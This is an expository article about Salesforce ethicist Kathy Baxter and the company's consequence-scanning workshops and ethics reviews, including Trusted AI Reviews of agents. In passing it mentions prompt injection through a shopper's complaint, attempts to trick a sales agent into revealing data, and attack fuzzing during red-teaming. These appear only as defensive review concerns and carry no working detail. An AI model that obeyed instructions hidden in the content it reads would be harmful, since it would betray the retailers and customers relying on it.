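# Kathy Baxter on Ethics Review and Consequence Scanning at Salesforce

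## Kathy Baxter and the origins of Salesforce's ethical AI team

Kathy Baxter is a psychologist by training and a principal architect at Salesforce, the San Francisco company whose software other businesses use to keep track of their customers. In 2018 she became the first person there to work full-time on the ethics of the company's products. Since then she has described in talks, interviews and articles how a corporate ethicist works with the people who build software to try to foresee what a product might do wrong, and when in its development someone checks.

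An ethicist at a software company doesn't write the code or set the schedule. She can persuade the people who do, or she may have the power to hold back a release, and it isn't obvious how much Baxter's practice relies on each. The evidence is also slanted, because nearly all of it comes from Baxter, Salesforce or organisations that worked with the company on what they published. It is good evidence of what the ethicists set out to do, but weaker evidence of what changed as a result.

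### From user research to a job in AI ethics

Baxter earned a bachelor's degree in applied psychology and a master's in engineering psychology (the study of how people perceive and use machines) at Georgia Tech. She told VentureBeat (2021) that the courses also gave her a grounding in research ethics. She then became a user-experience researcher, interviewing and observing people who use a product to learn what they need and where it fails them. Stanford Law School's *Kathy Baxter*, a conference biography, lists Oracle, eBay and Google as her employers before Salesforce. It also lists a user research textbook she co-wrote, which went into a second edition.

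Baxter started at Oracle in 1998, spent a decade at Google and joined Salesforce in 2015, according to Business Insider's *How Salesforce's AI ethics chief pitched her own job* (2019). She told the publication that a study she ran at Google in 2014 found that Google Search served job seekers badly, and that she pressed executives to fix it. Google released a job-search feature, but by her estimate about three years after she had left. As an ethicist, she would again face the difficulty of being right about a problem without the power to make anyone fix it.

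In 2016 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company would become "AI first." Baxter was then doing research for Service Cloud, Salesforce's software for customer-service departments, and Service Cloud's first AI product was going to be a chatbot. That same year Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. Tay adjusted its replies to the messages people sent it, and users soon found that the more hateful their messages were, the more hateful its replies became. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. On the Salesforce Developer Podcast, Baxter recalled her reaction: "Oh God, how do we not do that?"

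Baxter began reading about how language software works and how abuse and bias get into it, and shared what she found with the chatbot's developers. Part of the problem was training data, since developers often train language models on text from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. But Tay had also failed because people deliberately tried to break it, and clean data is not enough to prevent that. Since then, she has advised asking how someone might use a product with "intentional malice or alarming stupidity", and how a well-meaning person might use it in ways its makers never considered.

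Next she contacted the user researchers in other product lines who worked on Einstein, Salesforce's brand of AI features. She did all this on top of her regular job for about 18 months, and by 2018, she told VentureBeat, she was doing the equivalent of two full-time jobs.

Baxter needed to reach Richard Socher, then Salesforce's chief scientist, whose researchers built many of the models in the company's products. She had emailed him about her work, but he hadn't replied. In April 2018 he was due to close a small conference that she was attending. She told the people at the registration desk that she and Socher were supposed to be having coffee, which she admitted on the podcast was "not very ethical of me." She then waited behind a nearby pillar and gave him a three-minute pitch as he came in. Socher asked whether she had thought of doing this full-time as a research scientist. She hadn't,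 because she wasn't a computer scientist, but the question suggested that a full-time post was possible.

In August Baxter sent Socher a proposal for a new job, written as a V2MOM, Salesforce's standard planning document. The letters stand for vision, values, methods, obstacles and measures. The company, each team and each employee write one, and everyone in the company can read them all. Using this format, Baxter included ways to judge whether the job had succeeded. Socher took the proposal to Benioff, who agreed, and six days later she was on Socher's team. She stayed on the career ladder for user researchers because she had been doing the work under that title.

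Baxter tells this as a story about a company that rewards initiative, and it may well be one. But employee protest probably also helps explain why approval took only six days. In June 2018 Salesforce employees wrote an open letter against a contract with the US border agency, and in July Benioff announced a new office for the ethical use of technology. Baxter's proposal for similar work reached him a month later. She had approached Socher in April, before the letter, so the protest did not prompt the idea.

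### What Salesforce sells and what it cannot see

Salesforce mainly sells customer relationship management (CRM) software. Companies rent it over the internet to store records of customers and prospects, which their staff use to pursue sales, answer complaints and send out marketing. On the podcast, Baxter described a lot of the AI in these products as "very vanilla". One model classifies incoming requests, such as those about refunds or forgotten passwords, and routes them to the right employee. Another scores sales leads so that salespeople know whom to call first.

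Ethical oversight is difficult for Salesforce because it supplies a platform to other businesses, while Facebook and Google can watch what happens on their own services. Baxter told Business Insider in 2019 that Salesforce can see neither its customers' data nor the models they build with its tools. If a customer uses the tools irresponsibly, she said, "there's no way for us to know."

Salesforce can inspect its own models, which is how developers found a bias in an early lead-scoring model. When they added explanations of why the model rated a lead as good, they found that the strongest predictor was the first name John. The training data held far more men than women, and John was a very common name among the men, so the name was serving as a proxy for sex. The developers removed first and last names from the model and told other teams. Baxter says that no Salesforce model now uses names.

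The most Salesforce can do with a customer's model is build a warning into the software. Einstein Discovery, which customers use to make predictions from their own records, has a setting for "sensitive fields". According to Salesforce's own history of its ethics work, an administrator marks fields such as age, race or gender as sensitive, and the software flags other fields that correlate closely with them for the administrator to review. The usual example is the US ZIP code, which often correlates with race. A college that must admit students from its own state has a good reason to use it, but a bank that uses it to decide on loans may discriminate. The administrator decides whether to leave the field in, and if Baxter's description is right, Salesforce never learns what the administrator decided.

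Salesforce also uses contracts to restrict what customers do with its products. It forbids them to use Einstein Vision, its image-recognition product, for facial recognition, and in 2019 it barred them from selling semi-automatic weapons through its software. Rules like these are easier to enforce when the use is public, as with an online gun shop, than when only the customer can see it, as with a bank's internal lending model.

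Consumers seldom deal with Salesforce directly, but its software can still affect them. Business Insider reported that 50 women sued Salesforce in March 2019, alleging that the sex-trafficking site Backpage had used the company's data tools. Yoav Schlesinger, who joined Baxter in the ethical AI practice, speaks of a duty to "our customers' customers", people who have no contract with Salesforce and mostly don't know that its software holds their details.

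### How the office took shape

In July 2018 Benioff announced the Office of Ethical and Humane Use, which at first had little organisational connection to Baxter. The fullest history is the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), a case study the Forum produced with Salesforce employees and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. It is favourable to Salesforce, but it gives specific dates and organisation charts. In 2018 the company's work on ethics and accessibility was spread across separate departments. The new office belonged to the Office of Equality, under the chief equality officer, Tony Prophet, and dealt with policy on what customers may do with the software. Baxter's ethical AI practice was part of AI research, and the people who made products accessible to users with disabilities worked within user experience.

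Accounts differ on how the office began. The Female Quotient's *Kathy Baxter*, a short profile from an organisation that promotes women in business, traces it to the concerns about chatbots that she raised in 2016. The World Economic Forum's case study identifies the employees' letter as the catalyst. The charts support the letter as the origin of the office, while Baxter's practice is older and joined it later. The practice's start date is also slightly unclear. The Forum describes it as forming inside AI research from 2016, but Baxter was still a Service Cloud researcher then and moved to Socher's team only in August 2018.

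Salesforce hired Paula Goldman to lead the office as the company's first chief ethical and humane use officer. The Forum dates the hiring to December 2018 and Salesforce's history dates it to 2019, perhaps because she was appointed in one year and started in the next. Goldman came from Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, where she ran a group on technology and society. She had already been an outside member of Salesforce's advisory council on ethical use.

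By 2021 Goldman oversaw all the groups. The office had moved out of the Office of Equality and into the organisation that builds and markets Salesforce's products, and it now had three branches: ethics by design, which included Baxter's ethical AI practice; product accessibility and inclusive design; and ethical use policy. According to the Forum, the move was meant to give the office more direct influence on how the company designs and develops products. Goldman explained the thinking behind it in an interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, saying that the danger for people in her position is that colleagues see ethics as "some effort off in a corner". Moving the ethicists in beside the product teams addresses that isolation, but the case study has no before-and-after comparison to show whether it changed the products.

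Baxter's first year in the job also laid the groundwork for Salesforce's Trusted AI Principles, which commit the company to AI that is responsible, accountable, transparent, empowering and inclusive. None of the five is controversial, so the interest is in how they apply to particular products. Transparency mattered because customers did not trust a prediction unless they knew what it was based on. But a data scientist wants to see every factor and its weight, while a salesperson may give up on a screen with that much detail, so each team had to work out how much explanation its own users could take in. To make marketing more inclusive, the ethicists and a marketing team replaced targeting by demographic group with targeting by interests and behaviour, because an advertiser who shows make-up only to women misses the men who buy it. The office also has a set of ethical use principles, which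 guide policy on customers and cover human rights, privacy, safety, honesty and inclusion. Salesforce chose these after asking all of its employees, some 30,000 at the time, to rank the candidates.

Baxter told Tech Brew in *Salesforce’s principal AI ethicist on the state of AI regulation worldwide* (2024) that, outside Salesforce, she has been an unpaid visiting fellow at the US standards agency NIST, where she worked on its framework for managing AI risk, and an adviser to Singapore's government on the ethical use of AI and data. The Stanford biography lists her as a board member of the non-profit EqualAI, while the World Economic Forum's *Kathy Baxter* lists her as a senior advisor there.

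Both women appear to still work at Salesforce as of late 2026. Goldman gives her title as chief ethical and humane use officer and executive vice president of product on the website for her book *Manage the Machine* (2026). The Female Quotient lists Baxter as principal architect and vice president of responsible AI and technology. Salesforce's website still listed her as a principal architect in October, though with an old biography.

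### The product teams they work with

Salesforce's engineers use agile development, in which a team plans a small batch of work, builds it over a few weeks, reviews the result and plans again. In scrum, the most common version of agile, a team of perhaps ten people works from a backlog, an ordered list of everything it might build or repair. A product manager decides what the team builds and in what order. Engineers write the code, and designers work out what the user sees and does. User researchers find out whether the product suits its users, which used to be Baxter's job. Teams working on AI products also include data scientists or research scientists, who prepare the data and train the models.

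For an ethicist, the backlog matters most because the team has no time set aside to deal with a concern about possible harm unless it's listed there, even if everyone agreed with it in the meeting. Goldman told MIT Sloan Management Review that her staff meet scrum teams at the start of a project for consequence scanning, a short workshop on a product's possible intended and unintended effects. She said that ideas from the workshop go onto the team's backlog, but that the method is not foolproof.

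Baxter's team also reviews what each Salesforce product line, or "cloud", plans to build over the next two or three releases. Product teams present these plans at regular planning summits. When something looks risky, the ethicists contact the product manager to learn more, and they may discuss whether the product should exist at all.

Baxter's team does not contact most product teams. She says that it doesn't work with every team and that not every model needs its attention. Its size alone would force it to be selective. In 2021 she described the practice as something she and Schlesinger did together with researchers and product teams, and although she told Tech Brew in 2024 that many more people had joined, they still served a very large company. Salesforce tells new employees at orientation that ethics, like security, is everyone's responsibility, and trains them to recognise the more common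 risks, such as a sensitive variable in a model or a proxy for one. A team that the ethicists don't contact has to use that training, and any tools they have given it, to notice problems itself.

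## How a consequence-scanning workshop works

Consequence scanning came to Salesforce from Doteveryone, a British think tank that Martha Lane Fox founded in 2015 to promote responsible technology. Sam Brown created the method there, according to Safety Tech Network's *Consequence Scanning*, an account of a later session that Brown ran. Doteveryone had spent a year studying why organisations find it hard to build technology responsibly, it wrote in *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* (2019), a post for the British innovation centre Digital Catapult. It concluded that many practitioners could recognise problems in what they were making, but had no set time to raise them and no consistent way to deal with them. So it designed consequence scanning as an extra meeting in the agile cycle, simple enough to feel like the ones teams already held.

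### Doteveryone's method

In Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning*, a team answers three questions about a product or feature:

1. What are its intended and unintended consequences?
2. Which positive consequences does the team want to focus on?
3. Which consequences does the team want to mitigate?

A consequence can be harmful or welcome whether or not it was intended. Doteveryone's *Unintended Consequences Prompts* (2019) includes the case of classical musicians who began reading their scores from tablets, an unintended use that harmed nobody and presumably increased tablet sales.

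Doteveryone recommends running the session when a team first conceives a product, when it plans its roadmap and when it creates a feature. Running it early is better because people are less attached to work they haven't done yet. The team logs its answers, assigns responsibility for acting on them and moves the resulting tasks into its backlog.

Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure* describes the session on one page. The facilitator explains the focus and posts the intended consequences. Everyone then writes notes in silence, puts them up and groups similar ones together. A second quiet period lets people add ideas prompted by the other notes. Next, the group sorts the notes into three categories: "act" for consequences the team can deal with itself, "influence" for those it can affect but not control, and "monitor" for those beyond its control that it should still watch.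 The group then takes up the second and third questions, and everyone votes at the same time by sticking dots on the notes. Finally, the group discusses what the team can do, including any quick fixes, and people take responsibility for the actions. The silent writing and simultaneous voting presumably make it harder for the most senior person to set the list.

People tend to think of the consequences closest to their own jobs, so Doteveryone supplies prompts. Doteveryone's *Unintended Consequences of Digital Technology* (2020) has six categories:

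- imbalance in the benefits of technology, such as the digital divide
- unforeseen uses, including users nobody imagined
- erosion of trust, for instance through weak security
- impact on the environment, from materials and energy
- changes in norms and behaviours, such as what people find socially acceptable
- displacement and societal shifts, such as the automation of jobs

The 2019 version focused more on engineering concerns, with a category for weak reliability, security, monitoring and support. The later version puts more emphasis on inequality and trust. Engineers will probably think of a security hole without a prompt, but may need one to consider who gets no benefit from the product.

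### What Salesforce changed

Salesforce teaches its version of the workshop on Trailhead, its free training site. *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts* uses Doteveryone's six categories, and Salesforce describes its own changes as "slight tweaks". It calls the workshop's purpose "productive friction", meaning a checkpoint at which people pause for 45 to 90 minutes to consider the effects of what they are building.

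Salesforce describes the steps in *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop* and, in more detail, in *The Build with Intention Toolkit* (2021). Before the session, the organiser picks a narrow topic, such as a new app that routes field-service workers to their appointments. "A digital transformation of our marketing tools" would be too broad. The organiser invites people from different jobs and backgrounds and asks each to bring a list of consequences.

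The workshop itself usually takes an hour. The product manager or team leader recaps the feature, and the facilitators put the homework on a matrix with intended and unintended on one axis and positive and negative on the other. Then they offer prompts, such as what would happen to a community if everyone in the world used the feature. In one of Salesforce's examples, strangers lend each other things through an unmonitored marketplace, and criminals could use it to launder money. Participants add more notes and group them by theme.

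Next they sort the notes into act, influence and monitor. They vote on whether each consequence under act or influence is positive, negative or both, then discuss how to improve the balance and assign owners. Product managers and team leaders then hold a separate meeting, typically 30 minutes long, to set priorities and add the actions to the roadmap, engineering tasks or design briefs.

Doteveryone's structure already included grouping, sorting, dot voting and assigning responsibility. Salesforce added the homework, the drawn matrix and the scheduled follow-up meeting. The homework saves time during the workshop. The matrix makes the vote look a little redundant, because people have already classified each note as positive or negative, but voting can show that they disagree about where a note belongs. The follow-up meeting brings in people who can change the roadmap, but it also moves the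 decision about priorities out of the workshop where everyone raised their concerns.

Salesforce called the workshop Build with Intention in the 2021 toolkit and also widened its subject from ethics to include accessibility and inclusion. Salesforce drew on the Ethical OS Toolkit, a guide to technology's risks from the Institute for the Future and Omidyar Network, Goldman's former employer. Salesforce thanks 18 people for their contributions, including Baxter. A guide for participants, which the World Economic Forum reproduces, lists questions under five headings: protecting data, considering all populations, mitigating bias, increasing access, and preventing misuse.

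The toolkit's practice scenario involves a smart toilet. A data company offers free health insurance to anyone who installs one, and the toilet can detect pregnancy, infectious disease and drug use. The contract lets the company sell the data or share it with the government. Participants have to consider whether anyone should build this. None of Doteveryone's three questions is directly about that, and a team with a launch date might not bring it up unprompted.

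Baxter said on the podcast Radical AI in 2020 that people in every role on a team attend the workshop and work out solutions together. If the problem is with the content, the team adds guidance to the product to help users understand what they need to do. If it's in the underlying software, an engineer adds a guardrail so that an administrator can't flip a switch by accident. A guardrail is much stronger because it also protects against carelessness, while guidance helps only if someone reads it and wants to follow it.

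### A constructed example

In this invented example, a team at a business-software company holds a workshop on an AI agent it is building for retailers. The agent reads a shopper's complaint, looks up the order and drafts a reply, which one of the retailer's employees checks and sends.

The product manager narrows the topic to complaints that ask for a refund. She invites the engineers, the designer, a data scientist, a user researcher, a lawyer and a colleague who used to answer complaints. Using their homework, they quickly fill the positive, intended quadrant with faster replies, a steadier tone and more complaints answered per shift. Someone adds that the drafts could reveal a faulty product sooner, because the agent sees every complaint about it. The team hadn't planned that benefit but could now make it a feature.

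The facilitator then goes through the six categories. Under "imbalance in the benefits", the data scientist wonders whether shoppers who write fluently will get better offers than those who don't. Under "unforeseen uses", an engineer thinks of a shopper who hides instructions to the agent inside a complaint. Under "erosion of trust", the lawyer writes that a draft may promise a refund the retailer doesn't owe, and the former complaints worker writes that tired employees will send drafts without reading them. Under "changes in norms", the researcher notes that shoppers may come to assume that no person reads complaints. The group also raises jobs under "displacement" and the model's electricity use under "environment".

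The team groups the notes and sorts them. In the vote, "more complaints answered per shift" gets marks for both positive and negative. The product manager had filed it as the selling point, but to the former complaints worker it means a higher quota. The false refund draws the most concern, and the log ends up with entries such as these:

| Consequence | Category | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
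| A draft promises a refund the retailer doesn't owe | Act | Guardrail: block sending until the sum matches the retailer's policy | Engineer |
| Employees send drafts unread | Act | Guidance: highlight each promise the employee must check | Designer |
| Fluent writers get better offers | Act | Test drafts on the same complaint in plain and polished English | Data scientist |
| Retailers raise quotas | Influence | Advise retailers on workload in the set-up guide | Product manager |
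| Shoppers assume nobody reads complaints | Monitor | Ask about it in user interviews | User researcher |

At the follow-up meeting, the product manager schedules the refund guardrail and the writing test for the next batch of work, and the highlighting for the batch after that. The workload advice is on hold until someone writes the guide.

The false refund is a realistic worry. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of publicly reported failures by AI agents. Misinformation was the most common hazard, and damage to reputation was the main harm to the organisations that had deployed the agents. The researchers also tested whether existing guardrails and content-moderation systems would have prevented the incidents, and found a significant gap in protection. In the example, then, the engineer shouldn't close the ticket until someone has tried to get a false refund past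 the guardrail.

### What users of the method report

Salesforce has published little about the workshops' results. In its August 2020 account, it listed consequence scanning under training and awareness but didn't say how many product teams used it. Emily Witt, a user researcher at the company who had co-written the 2018 employee letter, called it useful for prompting teams to think about problems they might be missing. In the same account, Salesforce credited its ethics-by-design work in general with some specific features, such as a setting that lets students choose which personal details each instructor sees, but didn't link any of them to a workshop.

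The World Economic Forum's case study reports that 4,900 employees attended an ethics session in new-hire training, but not how many workshops were held, risks found or designs changed. The closest thing to a result is an anonymous participant's comment in Salesforce's toolkit. The participant said the exercise showed that the most obvious benefits of a planned feature went to Salesforce and its customers, and that it made the team think more about the end user. That is worth learning in an hour, although Salesforce had an incentive to choose a favourable comment.

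Outside Salesforce, the method seems to have spread slowly among people who work with the company's products. A contributor to Salesforce Ben, a website for these people, gave several talks on it over a year and gathered from the feedback that most people had never heard of it. Doteveryone's early evidence was also thin. Three months after the method's release, Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Making Waves* offered praise from a start-up's chief executive, who said the method had highlighted future issues and improved the team's dynamics. A respondent to its survey was only making a prediction about other people's teams when they said they could "definitely see how it would engage team members".

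*Consequence scanning* (2023) describes a one-hour workshop that the designers of GOV.UK Forms, a British government service for making online forms, ran while preparing to open the service to many more users. The workshop had two facilitators and used a shared online board so that absent colleagues could contribute. The group voted on the riskiest outcomes, and afterwards the designers decided what to deal with now, next or later and wrote action tickets. They found that the many activities left little time to talk, and suggested splitting the workshop into several sessions.

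The other organisation, mySociety, runs FixMyStreet, a service for reporting local problems to councils. It took up consequence scanning while extending the professional version of FixMyStreet from problems with things to problems with people, such as noise and antisocial behaviour. mySociety's *What is consequence scanning?* describes an extra step in which participants map which consequences cause others. If one problem leads to three more, the team can start with that one.

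Teams at GOV.UK and mySociety both found that a workshop can be held too early. The GOV.UK designers thought it was of little use for new and undefined ideas, and an early session at mySociety produced very general consequences, with people bringing their own assumptions. Salesforce, however, tells teams to hold the workshop as early as possible. A team can partly reconcile this advice by waiting until it knows what the feature is but meeting before anyone builds it. By then, though, people may no longer be comfortable asking whether the feature should exist.

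These reports come from people who ran the workshop and describe how it went. Testing whether it improves foresight would require comparing what a team lists in the workshop with what the same people list without it, and there doesn't seem to be a published trial of that kind. The design of *BLIP* (2024) would suit one. BLIP is a catalogue of technology's past harms, drawn from magazines and research papers. In the study, computer scientists first listed undesirable consequences in their own field from memory until they ran out. They also searched the web and used the catalogue, and two of the researchers independently counted the unique consequences from each condition. A company could test its workshop in much the same way if outsiders did the counting.

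Even a good score would measure only how many plausible harms people can name. The researchers accepted any consequence that already existed or was realistic, so a consequence could count without being likely for a particular product. In *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, Pang and Reinecke (2023) concede that harms are difficult to anticipate before a technology is in use, but argue that creativity methods can help, especially ones that build on existing knowledge and the views of varied stakeholders. Their position paper supports the idea behind the prompts but doesn't test it.

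Newer tools use a language model to supply the prompts. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI stands for responsible AI, reviews several, including AHA!, which generates short scenarios of how a given system might harm someone. A facilitator could use these scenarios when participants run out of ideas. They would help less with people who, like those in the title, don't think the subject concerns them. Baxter met the same reaction at Salesforce. She told Radical AI that audiences gasped at her examples of terrible AI, then said they only made sales software. That objection is harder to make in a workshop about the team's own feature.

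### Who is missing, and what happens to the log

Baxter says that all the roles attend, meaning the roles at Salesforce. Digital Catapult's post recommends including people from outside the core team, such as security, marketing, customer service and policy staff, but its "user representatives" are researchers and designers, employees who speak for users. mySociety's ideal is for the people who use a service to attend alongside the officials who run it.

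In the toolkit, Salesforce tells organisers to consider "What voices are missing?" and how to bring in customers, end users and communities, but it gives no procedure for doing so. This is harder for Salesforce than for a council because the people its software affects are mostly its customers' customers, and it may not want to show them an unreleased product. User researchers can share what they have learned from interviews, which is a reasonable substitute if they interviewed the right people.

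Voting adds to the problem. On the same podcast, Baxter objected to the argument that a harm affects only two per cent of users, because it is often "that same two percent over and over". A product team's vote could overlook the same people again. If only one person in a group of ten recognises a serious harm to a minority, that harm may get one dot. The facilitator would have to treat the dots as the start of a discussion and weigh how badly each consequence would hurt someone.

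Notes under "monitor" get even less attention, since the vote and the discussion of remedies in Salesforce's version cover only "act" and "influence." At the Safety Tech Network session, monitoring meant taking responsibility for learning more. Salesforce can't see into its customers' systems, so a team could file a serious misuse under "monitor" and have no way to monitor it.

Salesforce recommends keeping the log visible to the whole team, with an owner for each action, and following up with a written summary. The toolkit has no step for when an owner does nothing. It sets no deadline, assigns nobody outside the team to check the log, and doesn't require a release to wait for serious open items. Doteveryone recommends putting actions in the backlog, where the team will see them each time it plans, but the product manager still orders the backlog and can leave the same item at the bottom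 every time. Brown also recommends scanning again whenever the idea changes, which gives the team another chance to address neglected items, and acknowledges that a company's culture largely determines how people receive the exercise.

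## Ethics reviews during product development

A consequence-scanning workshop produces a list of concerns, and someone has to check later whether the product still has those problems. At Salesforce, this happens in an ethics review, which checks a product or model for possible harm at a set point in its development. Baxter's *AI Ethics Maturity Model* (2021) describes how companies come to hold these reviews and when they schedule them. She drew on Salesforce's experience and on conversations with people doing similar work at other large American technology companies. The paper is a practitioner's account of a common path, and it includes no evidence that companies further along release less harmful products.

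### Four stages of review

In the ad hoc stage, a single ethics expert occasionally reviews work for the few teams that ask, and uses any successes to win over other teams. Baxter was doing roughly this for the Einstein teams before she had the job.

A company reaches the organised and repeatable stage when executives support the work, agree on principles and form a team. It then adds ethics questions to its existing product reviews, often near the end of development, because this causes the least friction. The ethicists can't review every product, so the company trains its staff to bring them only those with moderate or high risk.

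In the managed and sustainable stage, checks run from the first idea until after release. Management requires workshops and documents such as model cards, which briefly explain how an AI model works, how developers tested it and where it should not be used. Engineers get tools to measure bias, and the company tracks the results over time.

Finally, in the optimised and innovative stage, ethics becomes part of planning and budgets. The company sets aside people and time in its roadmap to fix old problems and build features that help customers use AI responsibly. Some ethicists may work inside product teams while a central group sets the standards. A poor score on ethics measures can block a launch.

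### From first idea to release

Baxter also arranges the checks in a five-step development lifecycle, which she fits to the agile cycle. In the first step, scope, the team begins by asking "Should this exist?" It then states its assumptions, whom it is designing for, and which risks it already knows about. By the end of the step, the team should have a defined use and a list of risks, or have decided to drop the idea before building it.

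In the review step, the team asks whom the product will affect and whom it excludes. The team answers these questions through consequence scanning and user research, which should produce actions for the backlog.

During testing, the team measures bias in both the data and the model, asks affected communities for feedback and carries out ethical red teaming, in which testers try to make the product do something harmful. Baxter says nobody can show that a model is free of bias, so the team should report which kinds it looked for, how it measured them and what it found. She adds that a model that appears completely unbiased must have overfitted, meaning that it learned the quirks of its training data. That claim is too strong, because a useless model that gave every sales lead the same score would treat all groups equally without overfitting.

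To mitigate the problems found in testing, the team can correct the bias, retrain the model or add guidance inside the product. It then compares the new scores with the minimum for launch. This should produce a changed product and a record of the remaining problems.

The company publishes the model card at launch, then keeps logs, collects feedback and reassesses the product. Baxter says this later work is needed because laboratory measures only approximate what happens to people. Even if a facial recognition system has the same error rate for everyone, an innocent Black man who is misidentified may have a very different experience from an innocent white woman who is misidentified.

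### Ethical debt and the case for early review

Baxter uses the term "ethical debt" for the ethics problems that a team leaves in a released product. The term comes from technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later when they choose a quick solution over a good one. A team takes on ethical debt if it skips a bias assessment, or finds a bias and launches anyway. It should log the problem so that someone can fix it in a later release.

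Some of this debt is deliberate. In *Can vs. Should*, an October 2023 episode of LRN's podcast, Rob Katz, who co-leads Salesforce's responsible AI team, gave the example of a feature that explains an AI tool's output. The team might release a simple version and put the fuller one on its backlog. Katz's group tells teams which of its recommendations are essential, and the rest go on the backlog with the technical debt. He finds that engineers take a request more seriously in this form than as "a high-minded academic concept".

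The log can contain only what someone has found. A team that never assessed its model for bias has nothing to enter, so a short log may mean that a team was careful or that it hardly looked.

Baxter argues for early review largely because training data may not represent everyone a product will affect. If a reviewer discovers this before training, the team only has to find better data. Just before launch, a reviewer can do little about it, because the team would have to find new data and retrain the model, or remove the feature, and it probably already has a launch date to meet.

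On the Radical AI podcast, she compared this with her early career at Oracle, where usability engineers had to justify testing a product before launch to colleagues who wanted to release it and fix it later. The engineers made "painstaking calculations" of the return on investment and found that going back to fix things cost much more. "It's the same thing with ethical debt," she said.

She gave no figures for either kind of testing, and her example supports only part of the claim. An engineer noticed a bias early in the development of a sentiment-analysis model, which judges the feeling a text expresses. A small fix dealt with the bias but reduced accuracy by two per cent, a loss the product manager said he would happily accept. An early repair can therefore be easy, but the example includes no similar late repair for comparison. Late repairs can also be fairly easy. Developers had already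 built a lead-scoring model when they found that it favoured people called John, and they removed the name fields. Correcting the shortage of women in the data would presumably have taken much longer.

The comparison has another weakness that better figures wouldn't fix. A confusing screen costs a software company money because customers complain or buy something else, but when a biased model turns down a loan applicant, the applicant bears most of the harm and may never learn why. Baxter acknowledges that usability problems slow people down while decisions about credit or bail affect their lives. But a company that judges ethics reviews by its own return on investment will leave out most of that harm unless a lawsuit or a scandal costs it money.

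### Reviews before generative AI

Salesforce gave several examples of its reviews in 2020, including the Data Science Review Board. Leaders from research and data science ran the board, which reviewed models from prototype to finished product. It looked at how teams collected training data, whether they had removed bias from it and where new biases might have entered. The timing suits Baxter's argument, since a board that sees a prototype can still ask for different data. Salesforce said the board "encourages and enforces" good practice, but didn't describe any model that the board had sent back.

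The switch from demographic to interest-based advertising dealt with a problem that testing alone could miss. A model that shows an advertisement only to women may be working as designed, so someone has to question the design. However, interests and behaviour can still act as proxies for sex, and Salesforce published no figures on who saw the advertisements before and after the switch.

The ethicists never see customers' models. For those models, Einstein Discovery replaces a small part of a review by warning that a ZIP code may stand in for race. But the warning depends on comparing the ZIP code with the fields marked as sensitive, so a bank whose records don't include race presumably doesn't get one.

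Salesforce also encourages researchers to consult outside experts before they publish potentially high-risk work or code. The experts consider whether publishing is safe, whether the researchers have found all the risks and whether the safeguards are adequate. Baxter arranged such a consultation for the AI Economist, a project that used simulated economies to design tax policy. An obvious risk was that a government might trust the results more than the simulation justified. Salesforce didn't name the experts or say whether their advice changed anything.

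### Reviewing generative AI and agents

Reviewers have far more to check when a model writes emails than when it scores sales leads. They can compare lead scores for men and women, but an email model may produce a different text each time. Baxter told Tech Brew in 2024 that generative AI has many of the old risks "on steroids", along with newer ones such as hallucination, in which a model produces false information. Developers can reduce hallucination by having the model draw on the customer's records, but she warned that this fails if the records are incomplete or out of date.

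In Fiddler AI's *Managing the Risks of Generative AI with Kathy Baxter*, an interview apparently from early 2024, she again argued for early review. She said a company that runs adversarial tests only at the end is putting "Band Aids" on each terrible thing its AI does. Doing better can be expensive, because insults vary by region and the company needs data from each. A filter trained on US Spanish may miss what is offensive in Spain, Argentina or Mexico.

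Her argument about training data is weaker when Salesforce sends prompts to language models that other companies trained, because it can't replace the training data however early the ethicists get involved. At the start, they can still influence the choice of model, the purpose of the product and the points at which a person checks its output.

By February 2025 Salesforce had a standard procedure called the Trusted AI Review, which it described in the *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025). A product team submits a request and answers questions about its product. The ethicists score the answers and prioritize the riskiest products. They meet the team, list the ways its product could cause harm, and rate each risk with and without the proposed safeguards. If necessary, a separate testing team checks whether the safeguards work. The ethicists file their concerns as bugs in the engineers'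 tracking system. Each bug has an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and can delay a launch if it is unresolved.

This adds deadlines, which the workshop toolkit lacked. But the score depends on the product team's own answers, so a team that overlooks a danger could make its product look safer than it is.

One of the two examples Salesforce published was an AI agent that emails potential customers, answers common questions and schedules calls with salespeople. Reviewers considered what would happen if a recipient swore at it, asked about something culturally sensitive or tried to trick it into revealing data. They also worried that it would send emails no manager had seen. By default, the agent therefore holds emails for a while so that a manager can read them first. Salesforce admitted that this didn't solve the problem. The agent's emails sat in separate customer records, which made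 it hard for a manager to see what it was doing overall, and the dashboards that would help were still in development. This looks like a good example of ethical debt, though Salesforce didn't call it that.

The other product summarised students' records for university advisers. Reviewers feared that the summaries would repeat prejudices in advisers' notes or contain false information that made a student lose an opportunity. The developers instructed the model to avoid assumptions based on demographics and to use only the data in the student's profile, and they tested it for bias. The reviewers suggested more tests and approved the feature with these safeguards, which included letting advisers edit each summary before saving it. Relying on advisers to correct the summaries is a little optimistic, because Salesforce built the feature for advisers who have hundreds of students and too little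 time to read their records. Baxter told Fiddler AI that a person who can't judge whether an AI's decision is accurate and fair is "just a rubber stamp".

Salesforce's 2026 web page *How we build trusted AI* describes a five-step procedure: intake, triage, review, testing and implementation. Before the team builds much further, reviewers agree on safeguards and on the points where a person must step in. The company tracks the safeguards after release. Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents*, published in May 2026, reports that in its 2026 financial year the company reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 AI capabilities for customers, all before deployment. Reviews must be routine at that volume, but the published highlights don't include how many went beyond triage or led to a change.

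### Adversarial and employee testing

Goldman said in *From Code to Conscience*, an interview with a website about Salesforce development, that her office takes products with a higher potential impact on people's lives and tries "to break them before they ship". The testers begin with benchmarks, standard tests that score a model on qualities such as bias, privacy and toxicity. A poor toxicity score doesn't show what kind of toxic text the model writes, so they attack that weakness directly. Some testers act as malicious users, and others ask innocent questions that might still produce a biased or inaccurate answer. Salesforce also automates part of the work with "fuzzing", in which software generates random variations on attacks that have already succeeded and records which ones the model resists.

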